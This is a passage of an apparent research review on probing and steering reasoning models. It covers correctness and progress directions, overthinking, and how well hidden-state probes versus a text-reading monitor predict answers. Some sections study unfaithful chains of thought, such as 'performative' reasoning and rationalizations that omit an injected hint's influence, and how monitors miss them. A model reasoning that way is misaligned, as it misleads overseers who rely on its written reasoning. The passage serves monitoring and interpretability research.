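| Problems and token limit | No edit | Shortest of five | Concise prompt | α = 100 | α = 100 and concise prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 512 | 6 / 6 / 11 | 29 / 31 / 51 | 50 / 55 / 68 | 26 / 30 / 41 | 91 / 118 / 119 |
| MATH-500, 1,024 | 47 / 54 / 124 | 95 / 104 / 229 | 107 / 117 / 190 | 70 / 77 / 170 | 124 / 170 / 227 |
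| MATH-500, 2,048 | 112 / 122 / 273 | 137 / 156 / 332 | 153 / 172 / 302 | 102 / 113 / 273 | 142 / 192 / 284 |
| GSM8K, 256 | 0 / 0 / 2 | 7 / 7 / 20 | 7 / 8 / 13 | 4 / 5 / 7 | 27 / 33 / 70 |
| GSM8K, 512 | 21 / 27 / 99 | 50 / 60 / 216 | 66 / 81 / 167 | 28 / 34 / 118 | 80 / 96 / 176 |
| GSM8K, 1,024 | 40 / 47 / 247 | 63 / 74 / 294 | 85 / 100 / 273 | 38 / 46 / 223 | 81 / 104 / 211 |

This model often failed to put its answer in the required box. On GSM8K with a limit of 1,024 tokens, 247 unedited outputs finished, but the program could find an answer in only 47 of them. The number of correct answers therefore depends on formatting about as much as on math. The number of finished outputs is a better measure of the edit's effect on length, which was mixed. On GSM8K, the edit increased this number from 99 to 118 at 512 tokens but reduced it from 247 to 223 at 1,024 tokens. With the concise prompt,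 it fell from 273 to 211. The edit apparently shortened some traces and lengthened others.

For this model and dataset with the concise prompt, Eisenstadt and colleagues report that an α of 100 cut the average length from about 500 tokens to fewer than 350. That average can hardly include the unfinished outputs. According to the table, 89 of the 300 outputs reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, so even if the others had the shortest lengths consistent with the table, the average over all 300 would be about 450. If the chart describes the same runs, part of the reduction comes from leaving out the longest outputs.

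### What an edit at the last layer can change

At every attention layer, a transformer stores vectors for each token that later tokens look up. Eisenstadt and colleagues chose to edit the last layer partly because an edit after the last attention layer leaves these vectors unchanged. They interpret the shorter traces as evidence that the TPV is an active control signal in the model's computation rather than a passive correlate. The position of the edit suggests a narrower interpretation, though this is an inference from how transformers work, not a result from their paper.

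The model turns its last hidden state into one score for each token in its vocabulary by multiplying it by a matrix, U. It then converts the scores into probabilities. Without the normalization that comes just before this multiplication, the edited scores are:

U(h + αθ) = Uh + αUθ

Uh contains the scores the model would have produced without the edit. Uθ contains one number per token and doesn't depend on *h*, so the edit adds the same amount to the score of "Wait" at every step of every problem, and another fixed amount to the score of the marker that closes the trace.

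Suppose the only candidates for the next token are "Wait", "So" and the closing marker, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 percent. If the edit changes these scores by −1, 0.5 and 1, the probabilities become 27, 45 and 27 percent. In the middle of a calculation, where one digit already has nearly all the probability, the same changes would barely affect the probabilities.

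Both models normalize the hidden state by dividing it by its typical size, and Eisenstadt and colleagues do not say whether they make the edit before or after this step. If the edit comes after, the deduction is exact. If it comes before, the additions to the tokens' scores keep the same proportions, but their strength varies with the size of the hidden state, and all scores shrink or grow by a common factor, which works like a change in sampling temperature.

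An edit made after the last attention layer can affect later tokens only by changing the next one. If the edit makes the model write "So" where it would have written "Wait", the model continues from "So". *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) reports the same observation about its authors' own small model.

The experiment therefore cannot show that the model uses an estimate of its progress, because no layer remains after the edit to read the estimate, and later tokens have no access to it. It does show that the direction raises the scores of some words relative to others. This is expected, because the last hidden state mostly serves to predict the next token, and concluding words are more common late in a trace. Lowering the score of "Wait" and raising that of the closing marker would also shorten the traces of a model with no record of its progress.

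Researchers could test this by leaving the hidden states unchanged and adding αUθ to the scores, which should reproduce the results almost exactly if the deduction is right. They could then apply the bias to only a few tokens, such as the closing marker, "wait", "hmm", "again" and "so", in the amounts Uθ assigns. If this shortened the traces as much with the same accuracy, steering with the TPV would do no more than bias those few tokens. A test of whether the model uses a progress estimate would have to edit an earlier layer. It would compare the TPV with random vectors of the same length and check whether later tokens change even when the next token is held fixed.

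One result from Eisenstadt and colleagues is hard to explain if steering acts as a fixed bias. An α of 5 adds one-twentieth as much bias as an α of 100. Yet for the Qwen model on MATH-500 with 512 tokens, an α of 5 with the concise prompt gave 123 correct answers, compared with 53 for the prompt alone and 148 with an α of 100. For the Llama model, the same α raised the count only from 50 to 51. A small bias can change which word the model picks when two have nearly equal scores, but a jump this large in only one model may also come from another difference between the runs.

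### Steering away from errors

For correctness, the hope is more ambitious, because an edit would have to improve the reasoning and not only shorten it. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways to use their error probe on two ordinary Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. In the steering test, they took the probe's weight vector, scaled it to length 1 and called it ŵ. They then subtracted part of the hidden state along it:

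h′ = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ

This multiplies the hidden state's component along ŵ by 1 − α. An α of 1 removes the component, 2 reverses it, and 8 reverses it and makes it seven times as large. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | α = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 53 | 56 | 55 | 55 | 56 | 47 |
| 7 billion | 60 | 60 | 61 | 62 | 60 | 64 |

If this test used the same 200 problems as the detection results, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so none of the changes means much. The formula is also an odd way to push toward right answers, because an α above 1 reverses the differences between states. If one state looked less like an error than another before the edit, it looks more like one afterwards. An α of 1 is easier to interpret because it removes the direction, which tests whether the model needs it. Removing it changed accuracy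 by 1 or 2 points.

They also sampled 12 solutions per problem and kept the one that the probe rated least likely to be wrong. This gave the smaller model an accuracy of 62 percent, compared with 56 percent for a random choice and 75 percent for a majority vote. At least one of the 12 samples was right for 88 percent of the problems. For the larger model, the probe's choice was right 70 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a random choice. This test doesn't change the model's computation, so it can't show whether the signal is causal. The results show that the probe is poor at comparing solutions to the same problem, which is more consistent with its modest results on such comparisons than with its headline AUROC of 0.95.

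As a test of causation, self-correction has a similar problem. When the models had to redo every answer, accuracy fell by 3 points for both. When they retried only the wrong answers, accuracy rose by 1 point, so even a perfect error detector would have gained no more than that. The models' ability to repair wrong solutions limited the gain, as it did for the arithmetic models that Sun and colleagues had retry their mistakes.

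The fourth method, activation patching, takes hidden states from a correct solution and inserts them while the model writes a new one. Yuan and colleagues applied it to problems that the model solved only some of the time, either replacing the new solution's states with those from the correct solution or blending the two. They also subtracted the error direction on the same problems. The table again gives accuracy in percent.

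| Edit | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 33 |
| Replace with states from a right solution | 35 | 33 |
| Blend in 30 percent | 52 | 20 |
| Blend in 50 percent | 0 | 7 |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 0.5 | 65 | 47 |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 2 | 61 | 47 |

These percentages could come from as few as 23 and 15 problems. If so, the larger model's rise from 33 to 47 percent is a change from 5 to 7 correct answers out of 15, which is consistent with either no effect or a useful one.

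Yuan and colleagues consider patching their strongest test and conclude from it that the error signal is diagnostic, not causal. But patching changes much more than the error signal. A hidden state also encodes the current word and the current step of the solution, and two solutions rarely match word for word. A half-and-half blend of two states may be unlike any state the model produces, which could explain why it did worse than full replacement. The incoherent output shows that the model depends on its hidden states, but not that the part correlated with errors has no effect on the output.

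They also write that reinforcement learning does not close the gap between detecting errors and fixing them, but they report intervention results only for the two ordinary models. They ran only detection tests on their reasoning model.

### A wider search in a very small model

Every steering test requires the model to generate new text, so a broad search takes a lot of compute. Nwadike and colleagues avoided this by training a four-layer transformer with 3 million parameters from scratch on a number puzzle. The player combines up to six given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model writes down each move and the numbers that remain, writes BACK when it returns to an earlier state, and ends with a complete expression. It solved 71 percent of the test puzzles.

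Suppose the numbers are 10, 50 and 75 and the target is 425. After 10 × 50 = 500, the target is still reachable, because 500 − 75 = 425. After 10 × 75 = 750, no operation on 50 and 750 gives 425, so the model has to go back. Every state in a trace can therefore be labeled exactly as reachable or unreachable, in addition to the label for the final answer. Nwadike and colleagues illustrate a dead end with the numbers 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 and the target 425, but the target is reachable, since 3 − 10/10 = 2, 50/2 = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425. If a program computed the labels by exhaustive search, only the illustration is wrong.

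They built candidate directions in three ways. The first was the weight vector of a linear probe, and the second was the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong cases. For the third, which they call direct optimization, they froze the model and adjusted a single vector until adding it made the tokens of a right final answer as likely as possible. Because this doesn't use a probe, it could find a useful direction that probes miss. They used the first two methods for both labels and direct optimization only for final answers.

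They repeated this at several points in the trace, such as the operator, the result of a move and the state after BACK, and at 41 locations in the network (attention heads, hidden states between layers, feed-forward outputs and the final hidden state). Direct optimization could use only 30 of these locations, because an edit after the last attention layer cannot directly influence the scores of later answer tokens. Attention heads gave the most stable directions, but even there the directions for reachability and for a correct final answer were about 60 degrees apart, so correctness does not seem to correspond to a single direction in this model.

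Nwadike and colleagues used validation data to choose 236 steering settings and tested each on 256 or 512 new puzzles, which the model attempted once with steering and once without. The table shows some of the results for attention heads, each based on 256 puzzles.

| Direction | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 5 | 4 |
| Direct optimization | 5 | 3 |
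| Probe, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

Steering fixed at most five puzzles in this experiment. At its usual accuracy, the model would get about 74 of the 256 wrong. Steering also rarely changed whether the next state was reachable, and when it did, it sometimes made the state reachable and sometimes unreachable.

None of the variations Nwadike and colleagues tried gave a consistent gain. They steered different numbers of heads, picked heads at random, reversed the vectors, steered other parts of the network, and used reachability directions to influence final answers. Steering before every move, or also after each resulting or restored state, changed more answers but mainly increased the number that got worse. The optimized vectors had more effect at their original length than when scaled to length 1, but that effect also did more harm than good.

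The edits changed the length of the traces, the number of BACK moves, and whether the final expression was well formed. These changes varied with the method, the location, and the point in the trace, and no pattern of changes accompanied better reasoning. The failure therefore can't be due only to edits that were too weak to have any effect.

The results match the main finding of Yuan and colleagues: correctness could be read from hidden states, but steering did not reliably improve answers. They are stronger evidence because they cover many more directions and locations and include a method that needs no probe. Nwadike and colleagues conclude more cautiously that familiar linear steering may not capture what matters for reasoning accuracy.

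Even so, a modest gain could have gone undetected. If steering had fixed 10 answers and spoiled 3, a gain of nearly 3 percentage points on 256 puzzles, a two-sided sign test would still have given a p-value of 0.09. The steering strength also seems to have been chosen from little data. The chart comparing strengths uses 16 validation puzzles per setting, and the model would usually get only about five of those wrong. Direct optimization is also limited in this task because the same vector has to serve thousands of puzzles with different answers. It can shift the model's general behavior, but it can't encode the solution to any one puzzle. It is unknown how far results from a 3-million-parameter model on one type of puzzle apply to large reasoning models.

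### Attempts in a looped model

Kirin tried to improve Ouro-RLTT's answers by steering with correctness signals. The steering directions included a probe's weight vector (at uncalibrated and calibrated strengths), the difference between average states for right and wrong answers, and the gradient of a probe's score. Three other methods used small trained networks to compute the steering vector. None consistently changed the success rate on held-out questions.

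The clearest failure was a network trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward rose during training, but on 12 held-out tasks with four samples each, steering with it gave 23 correct answers out of 48, compared with 22 for a random direction of the same size and 21 for the unsteered model.

These tests are much weaker than those on the number puzzle, and several used only six tasks. Kirin added the vectors at the last token of the prompt, and their effect lasted for about 32 tokens. At the highest strength, a vector of length 1 changed each number in the hidden state by about 0.0003 on average, compared with 0.016 for the calibrated vectors. The probe's vector and the difference of averages are both reasonable estimates of a correctness direction, but they were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.10.

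Other interventions acted on the computation in different ways:

- **Branching.** Kirin copied the model's state partway through, disturbed the copy slightly and let it continue. On four tasks, plain sampling found a right answer in 75 percent of cases and the disturbed copies in 61 percent.
- **Pruning.** A probe chose which disturbed copies would continue. In 92.8 percent of cases, a copy had the same outcome as the state it came from, so the experiment could not show whether the probe chose well.
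- **Extra loops.** More loops helped a lot, from 38 percent of 50 questions solved with one loop to 84 percent with two. But giving extra loops to the questions that a probe rated as hard did not beat a random assignment of the same loops.
- **Light training.** Kirin trained a small add-on to the weights so that adding a fixed direction would go along with right answers. On 90 new questions, adding the direction changed success by 0.8 points, with an interval from −3.6 to 5.0, and the add-on lowered the model's accuracy without the direction by 9.4 points.

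Kirin states that these negative results hold only for the methods, strengths and sample sizes it studied, and that the steering directions came from older probes, not the one that reads the first 48 tokens. Kirin found no support for the explanation that the edits pointed away from everything that matters for success, but this check had only 8 correct branches among 344. The next explanation it proposes to test is that nothing in the model's training tied these directions to outcomes.

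*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Lihao Sun and colleagues, 2026), which Kirin cites, does report gains on long problems from steering hidden states along the paths they take in right and wrong solutions. A single vector for the whole trace may therefore be too crude.

### Interpreting failed edits and shorter traces

Steering can fail even when the model uses the signal, because the edit may miss the part of the hidden state that the model reads. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is a correctness signal plus some unrelated disturbance, and the second is the disturbance alone. A probe recovers the signal by subtracting the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But only the first number changes with correctness, so the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers points along (1, 0). Steering with the probe's weights also changes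 the second number. If a later layer uses that number for something else, the edit does damage unrelated to correctness.

The intervention can also be applied at the wrong layer or token. The model may have already used the signal in an earlier layer, or the intervention may remove only one of several copies. The model can also rebuild the signal at the next token, because the text and the stored vectors for earlier tokens still contain the evidence.

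A bigger problem is that these studies mostly measure whether answers improve when an edit pushes the state toward "correct". Suppose an edit raises the correctness reading from 0.05 to 0.95 in the trace that has reached 45 when the right answer is 46. If the model ignores the signal, nothing changes, but if it uses the signal to decide whether to check its work, it will be more likely to stop at 45. Accuracy doesn't improve in either case, so a lack of improvement can't show whether the model uses the signal.

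A better test would measure how steering affects checking. Researchers could push the state after a right intermediate answer toward "wrong" and count how often the model reopens the problem, then push the state after a wrong answer toward "right" and count how often the model accepts it. Nwadike and colleagues come closest to this with their BACK counts, but they report the effects of reversed vectors only on reachability and final answers, so it is unclear whether pushing toward "unreachable" makes their model go back more often.

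Steering does work for some behaviors of reasoning models. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, 2025) identifies directions in two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models that control how often they backtrack or express uncertainty. Nwadike and colleagues also cite studies in which steering against excessive reflection raised accuracy. A general resistance to steering therefore doesn't explain the failures with correctness directions.

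A shorter trace after steering is hard to interpret, because an edit can shorten a trace without changing any estimate of progress. It may instead reduce backtracking or change the model's style. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, for example, describes a steering vector that governs transitions between slow and fast thinking. In experiments by Eisenstadt and colleagues, a concise prompt also shortened traces without any edit.

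Raising a progress estimate and suppressing hesitation should have the most different effects before the model has found an answer. If the model relies on the progress estimate, raising it should make the model wrap up early and guess. Suppressing words such as "wait" should leave the first solution intact and remove the repeated checks. The Qwen results on MATH-500 at 512 tokens, with 100 correct answers and only 6 wrong ones, look more like the effect of fewer checks. The 12 wrong answers at 2,048 tokens, compared with 2 without the edit, could be guesses or mistakes that a later check would have caught. Eisenstadt and colleagues could check this in their existing traces by comparing where each trace first states its answer with where it ends.

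## Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

The usual measure of overthinking compares the point where a trace first reaches the right answer with the point where it ends. Chen and colleagues used it in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (December 2024), an early paper on models in the style of OpenAI's o1. According to Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025), Chen's team counted every token after the first correct answer as overthinking.

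### How early the right answer appears

In *DyCon*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how early the right answer appears in a trace. They split each trace into steps at the blank lines, used a language model to find the first step containing the right answer, and divided that step's number by the total number of steps. The median ratio was 0.327 for QwQ-32B and 0.427 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with a 7-billion-parameter distilled model in between. In half of QwQ-32B's traces, at least two thirds of the steps came after the right answer first appeared. The ratios varied widely from trace to trace, so no fixed cutoff would suit them all.

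The ratio is easy to overinterpret. It is undefined for a trace that never reaches the right answer, and it counts steps, which differ in length. An answer may also first appear as a guess that the model has good reason to check. Computing the ratio also requires the answer key, which the model doesn't have.

Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues prefer to define overthinking as starting when one more "sub-thought" adds less accuracy than a chosen threshold. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide traces into sub-thoughts, each of which is complete and contains an answer, and measured accuracy as the number of sub-thoughts grew. Their case study is a set of date calculations, such as finding the date a thousand or more days from a given one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

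| Model | After 8 sub-thoughts | After 9 | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 63.25 | 62.05 | 52.87 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.76 | 85.06 | 83.84 |

The percentages fit a test of about 330 questions, so the larger model answered about 34 fewer questions correctly by continuing to the end. The smaller model answered 3 fewer, a difference that could be chance. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues picked the eighth sub-thought after looking at these curves, so a stopping point fixed in advance would probably do a little worse. Some of the larger model's drop in accuracy may also come from traces that reached the token limit.

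One analysis found two patterns in traces that propose at least three answers. Qwen3-235B explores different answers, and it may reach the right one at any stage and then abandon it for another. In the other models analyzed, including Qwen3-32B, the early answers are nearly always wrong and the last one is usually right. These models waste text at the end by repeatedly verifying their last answer.

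Neither pattern shows whether a question needed a reasoning trace at all. For that, Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues compared the thinking and non-thinking modes of the same models. Part of their results for Qwen3-235B:

| Questions | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with thinking | Words without | Words with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-grade math | 97.4% | 100.0% | 47 | 320 |
| GSM8K | 74.8% | 91.5% | 118 | 1,022 |
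| Dates, easiest level | 95.9% | 99.4% | 71 | 261 |
| Dates, middle level | 32.2% | 52.5% | 309 | 2,486 |
| Dates, hardest level | 8.7% | 45.4% | 324 | 3,336 |

They conclude that thinking helps only in a narrow middle range of difficulty and is wasted on tasks beyond a model's capacity. The results on easy questions fit the first claim, but the second is harder to accept because the largest gain in the table, 37 points, is on the hardest dates. They found almost no benefit from thinking in any of 14 models on questions that test recall.

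### Three ways to find the answer in a prefix

All of these measures require knowing the right answer. Boppana and colleagues instead asked how early they could predict a model's final answer, right or wrong, and how early the text revealed it. They studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 120 billion, on two multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU-Redux is a corrected set of exam questions, most of them requiring recall, from 57 subjects. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 of the harder GPQA questions.

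They applied three methods to the same prefixes. For the first, they trained an attention probe for each layer on prefixes of random length from MMLU traces, so that the probes would not depend on how much the model had written. They tested the probes on 528 other MMLU questions and then, without further training, on 157 GPQA questions.

Their second method, forced answering, needs no training. After closing the trace, they insert the beginning of an answer and compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D. The third method uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor that reads the prefix and predicts which option the model will choose. They instruct it not to solve the question itself and to return "N/A" until the text leans toward an option.

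The attention probe was necessary because linear probes on single tokens failed. On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, the best linear probe was 31.9 percent accurate and the best attention probe 88.0 percent, with chance at about 28 percent. A linear probe applies the same weights to whichever token comes last in the prefix. If that token is "the" in a sentence about option D, its hidden state may have little to do with the model's eventual choice of B. The attention probe can give most of the weight to the informative tokens. If 10 of 500 tokens encoded the answer, a linear probe at a random position would read one of them 2 percent of the time, whereas the attention probe could use all ten. Linear probes do better in other studies partly because researchers choose the position, such as the end of an intermediate answer or the equals sign of a sum.

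The 88 percent is an average over whole traces, including late positions where the text may already state the answer. Such a flexible probe might also work out part of the answer itself. Boppana and colleagues trained an identical probe on random labels, found that it performed at chance, and concluded that the original probe only reads information out. But any probe trained on random labels, however powerful, would perform at chance on new questions, so this control is weak evidence about how much computation the probe adds. Forced answering is better evidence because it involves no probe.

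### The gap between the probe and the monitor

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up later. In one example, a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave option B more than 90 percent confidence as soon as the prompt ended. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On GPQA, all three methods began with much lower accuracy and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call traces like those on MMLU performative and traces like those on GPQA genuine.

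They summarize the difference between the monitor and the probe as a "performativity rate". They fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the trace and average the difference between the two slopes. For example, if the monitor's accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.95 and the probe's from 0.75 to 0.95, the average slopes over the whole trace are 0.65 and 0.20, so the rate is 0.45.

| Model and benchmark | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
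|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

In the invented example, the rate equals the amount by which the probe's lead shrinks from start to end, so a constant lead gives a rate of zero. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 0.012 on GPQA therefore does not mean that the text reveals the answer as early as the hidden states do. Boppana and colleagues report that the probe and forced answering stayed ahead of the monitor there. GPT-OSS fits the division into performative and genuine traces less well, since its rate on GPQA is about half its rate on MMLU.

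The monitor's instructions also widen the gap. An "N/A" cannot match the final answer, whereas a reader allowed to solve the question could often guess the answer to a recall question at once. The gap measures how long the reasoning continues before a committed answer appears in the text, not how much a capable overseer could infer from the question and the text together. The comparison with strong text-only baselines tests that inference.

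The gap was smaller in smaller models. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test with four distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. The best probe's accuracy, averaged over the trace, was 55 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 64 percent for 7 billion, 72 percent for 14 billion and 73 percent for 32 billion, against 88 percent for the full model. For the smallest model, accuracy started near chance and rose sharply in the second half of the trace. The researchers suggest that larger models store more of the facts in their weights, so they can recall answers that smaller models have to work out. This is plausible, but the models differ in more than size, since the distilled ones were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces. Probes also failed at most layers of the two larger distilled models, perhaps because probe training was unstable.

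### Reversals in confident traces

If a model's reasoning were only for show, one might expect the model to write "wait" as often when its answer is settled as when it isn't. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark each step in which the model backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realization. They called a trace highly confident if the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or more throughout, as it did in 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU traces.

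These turning points were about twice as common in the less confident traces as in the highly confident ones. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.020 turning points per step in highly confident traces and 0.045 in the others, and GPT-OSS had 0.053 and 0.096. This difference is smaller than the abstract suggests when it describes turning points as occurring "almost exclusively in responses where probes show large belief shifts".

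Part of the discrepancy comes from whether turning points are counted per step or in total. Across all of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU steps, the rate was 0.038 turning points per step. The rates of 0.020 for highly confident traces and 0.045 for the others average to 0.038 only if the highly confident traces contain roughly 28 percent of the steps. The other traces would then contain 72 percent of the steps and about 85 percent of the turning points. Even that share does not support the abstract's wording, because the other traces include any whose probe confidence held steady at 85 percent without a large shift.

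Boppana and colleagues also checked whether, within a trace, a turning point follows within ten steps of a 20-point change in the probe's leading probability. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after such a change. They found no relation on GPQA. The order seemed to reverse for GPT-OSS, and the results changed with the size of the window. They conclude that the timing follows no consistent pattern.

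### Exiting on the probe's own answer

Boppana and colleagues also used the probe to end traces early. They took its top option as the answer, so the model did not have to write a conclusion. They compared this option with the correct answer, not with the model's eventual choice.

With a threshold of 95 percent on MMLU, the exits saved 68 percent of the tokens and kept 97 percent of DeepSeek-R1's original accuracy, so an accuracy of 90 percent would drop to about 87. With a threshold of 80 percent on GPQA, they saved 50 percent of the tokens and also kept 97 percent of the accuracy. The abstract gives savings of up to 80 percent on MMLU and 30 percent on GPQA, "with similar accuracy". Different thresholds could explain why the MMLU figure is higher than in the body and the GPQA figure lower, but Boppana and colleagues do not state which thresholds they used for the abstract's figures.

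For DeepSeek-R1, the probes were well calibrated on both MMLU and GPQA, even though they were trained only on MMLU. For GPT-OSS, the transferred probe was overconfident on GPQA. The method also requires a fixed set of options, since a probe with four outputs can't produce a number or a proof.

The MMLU result should be compared with answering without any reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 was already accurate when forced to answer at the beginning of its traces, and Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues found that thinking hardly helps on recall questions. A system that recognized such questions and answered them immediately might save more than 68 percent. This makes the GPQA result more interesting, though it rests on 157 questions and on thresholds chosen using the test results.

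### Answers that precede the reasoning

In the clearest cases, the answer is at least partly fixed before the model writes anything. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) examines two non-reasoning models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, on four kinds of questions. A chain of thought barely changed the larger model's accuracy on questions about anachronisms (87.4 percent without one and 87.8 with one), but raised it from 65.4 to 89.6 percent on logical deduction. The model often has to work out the answer to logic questions in the text, so hidden states from before the chain of thought should predict the final answer less well on these questions than on the other tasks.

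The paper also steers the model along a probe's direction. In one sports question, the model wrote a true premise and answered correctly. When the researchers added the "yes" direction to the hidden states during generation, the answer flipped and the chain of thought claimed that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, as one would expect if the text justifies an answer the model has already settled on. But the steering was also active while the model wrote the premise, so it could have produced the false claim directly. This is also only one example.

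Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used hints to create answers with a known outside cause. They asked three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters each multiple-choice question twice, once plain and once with a hint pointing to one option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag in the prompt's formatting. They called an answer motivated if the model switched to the hinted option after choosing another on the plain question, and aligned if it chose the hinted option both times. They kept only chains of thought that did not mention the hint, so the two kinds can look the same to a reader.

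A nonlinear probe trained on the hidden state just before the chain of thought predicted which answers would be motivated, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82 depending on the model, dataset and hint type. When the task was only to separate motivated from aligned answers, this early probe did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the whole chain of thought. A probe at the end of the chain of thought did better than GPT-5-nano, clearly for two models and by a smaller margin for Llama.

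The comparison favors the probe because it learned from thousands of labeled examples, while GPT-5-nano had only a description of the task. A classifier fine-tuned on the same text might narrow the gap, as one did in Kirin's tests. The probe could also score above chance without detecting the hint's influence. A hint should sway a model most easily on questions where it is unsure of its own answer, so the probe might only be recognizing such questions.

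Mirtaheri and Belkin also traced the hint through the chain of thought. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU with the expert's opinion as the hint, a probe on one middle layer identified the hinted option with 99 percent accuracy at the start, close to the 25 percent expected by chance in the middle, and 95 percent at the end. This fits the failure of single-token probes on DeepSeek-R1, because information about an answer can fade from the current token and return when the model needs it. The experiments don't measure how often a reasoning model rationalizes without a planted answer, because they used injected hints, limited outputs to 2,048 tokens, and ran only Qwen3-8B in a thinking mode.

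### Whether the decision to stop uses the signal

Models may continue because the signal has little effect on whether they stop. A probe can find a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones even if that direction has almost no effect on the probability of the closing marker. The model would then continue after 46 whether the probe's reading was 0.5 or 0.95.

The savings from exit rules fit this explanation, including the 24 percent that Zhang, Chen and colleagues saved with a correctness probe. Tu and colleagues added the missing connection themselves. They fitted a linear regression from hidden states to the logarithm of the number of tokens remaining in the trace, and raised the score of the closing marker when the estimate was low. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's outputs shrank from 1,494 tokens to 414, while accuracy fell from 95 to 94 percent. On AIME 2024, outputs shrank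 only from 21,493 to 19,481 tokens, and accuracy did not change. Raising the score of a single token was therefore enough to remove most of the text on easy problems. But the regression estimated remaining length, which reflects how the model usually continues, so the result doesn't show that the model leaves an estimate of correctness unused.

Boppana and colleagues' counts suggest a weak connection between a trace's length and how settled its answer is. Highly confident traces made up 41 percent of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces but, by the estimate above, only about 28 percent of the steps, which would make them a little over half as long as the others on average. The same calculation for GPT-OSS gives a ratio of about 0.6. Highly confident traces also had fewer reversals per step. Easy questions could cause both the confidence and the shorter traces, so this doesn't prove that confidence leads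 a model to stop. It does rule out a version of the explanation in which length is unrelated to how settled the answer is.

An experiment would have to change the reading and measure how that affects the probability of the closing marker. The failed attempts to steer correctness mostly measured accuracy instead.

### Whether training gives a reason to stop

Boppana and colleagues attribute the extra reasoning to the training objective. Reinforcement learning mostly rewards a reasoning model for its final answer. Suppose training rewards only right answers, the chance of one is 0.990, and another 1,000 tokens of checking would raise it to 0.992. The check then raises the expected reward, however long it takes. If training also subtracted 0.005 for every 1,000 tokens, the check would lower the expected reward.

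Boppana and colleagues borrow a framework from the philosopher Paul Grice, who described conversation as cooperation between speakers who try to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say no more than necessary. An outcome reward encourages relevant and well-supported text, because such text helps the model reach the right answer, but it does not encourage brevity or clarity. A trace can therefore be sensible and on topic yet hide an early commitment to an answer in pages of deliberation. They argue this without testing it, and they note that DeepSeek-R1's actual reward was more complicated.

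The reward on easy questions can't explain the extra checks, because a model that always answers correctly earns the same reward for long and short traces. The model probably learns to check on hard problems, where checking raised the reward, and then applies the habit to easy ones. That would explain why Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues found outputs 5 to 20 times slower on simple questions, both in models trained by reinforcement learning and in models trained to imitate such models, since imitation would pass the habit on.

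Other causes could produce the same pattern. A direct test would train two copies of one model, with and without a length penalty, and compare the gap between probe and monitor on MMLU. If models keep reasoning because extra tokens aren't penalized, the penalty should shorten confident traces most. Researchers already train models with length penalties to reduce overthinking, so suitable models probably exist. An easier test could use GPT-OSS, which Boppana and colleagues ran only with high reasoning effort. If its gap on MMLU shrank at a lower setting, much of its reasoning text on MMLU would depend more on the requested effort than on the question.

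### Whether continued checking pays

Continuing may also be a sound policy, because some checks repair a wrong answer. Let p be the chance that the current answer is right, r the share of wrong answers that further reasoning would repair, and s the share of right answers that it would spoil. Continuing changes accuracy by

(1 − p) · r − p · s

which is positive as long as p is below r / (r + s). If checks repair 60 percent of wrong answers and spoil 1 percent of right ones, continuing helps until the model is about 98 percent sure to be right. Under those conditions, a model that checks an answer with a 95 percent chance of being right is not overthinking, even though the check leaves the answer unchanged most of the time.

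Few studies report both r and s, but both can be calculated from the 210 MMLU-Pro attempts on which Wang and colleagues tested ROM. In the full traces, 5 of the 44 answers that were wrong at ROM's exits became right, and 10 of the 166 right ones became wrong. That makes r about 11 percent and s about 6 percent, so continuing would help only where the chance of being right was below about 65 percent. At the exits, that chance averaged 79 percent. The counts are small, and the full traces had a short token limit, so some answers counted as having become wrong may come from traces that never finished.

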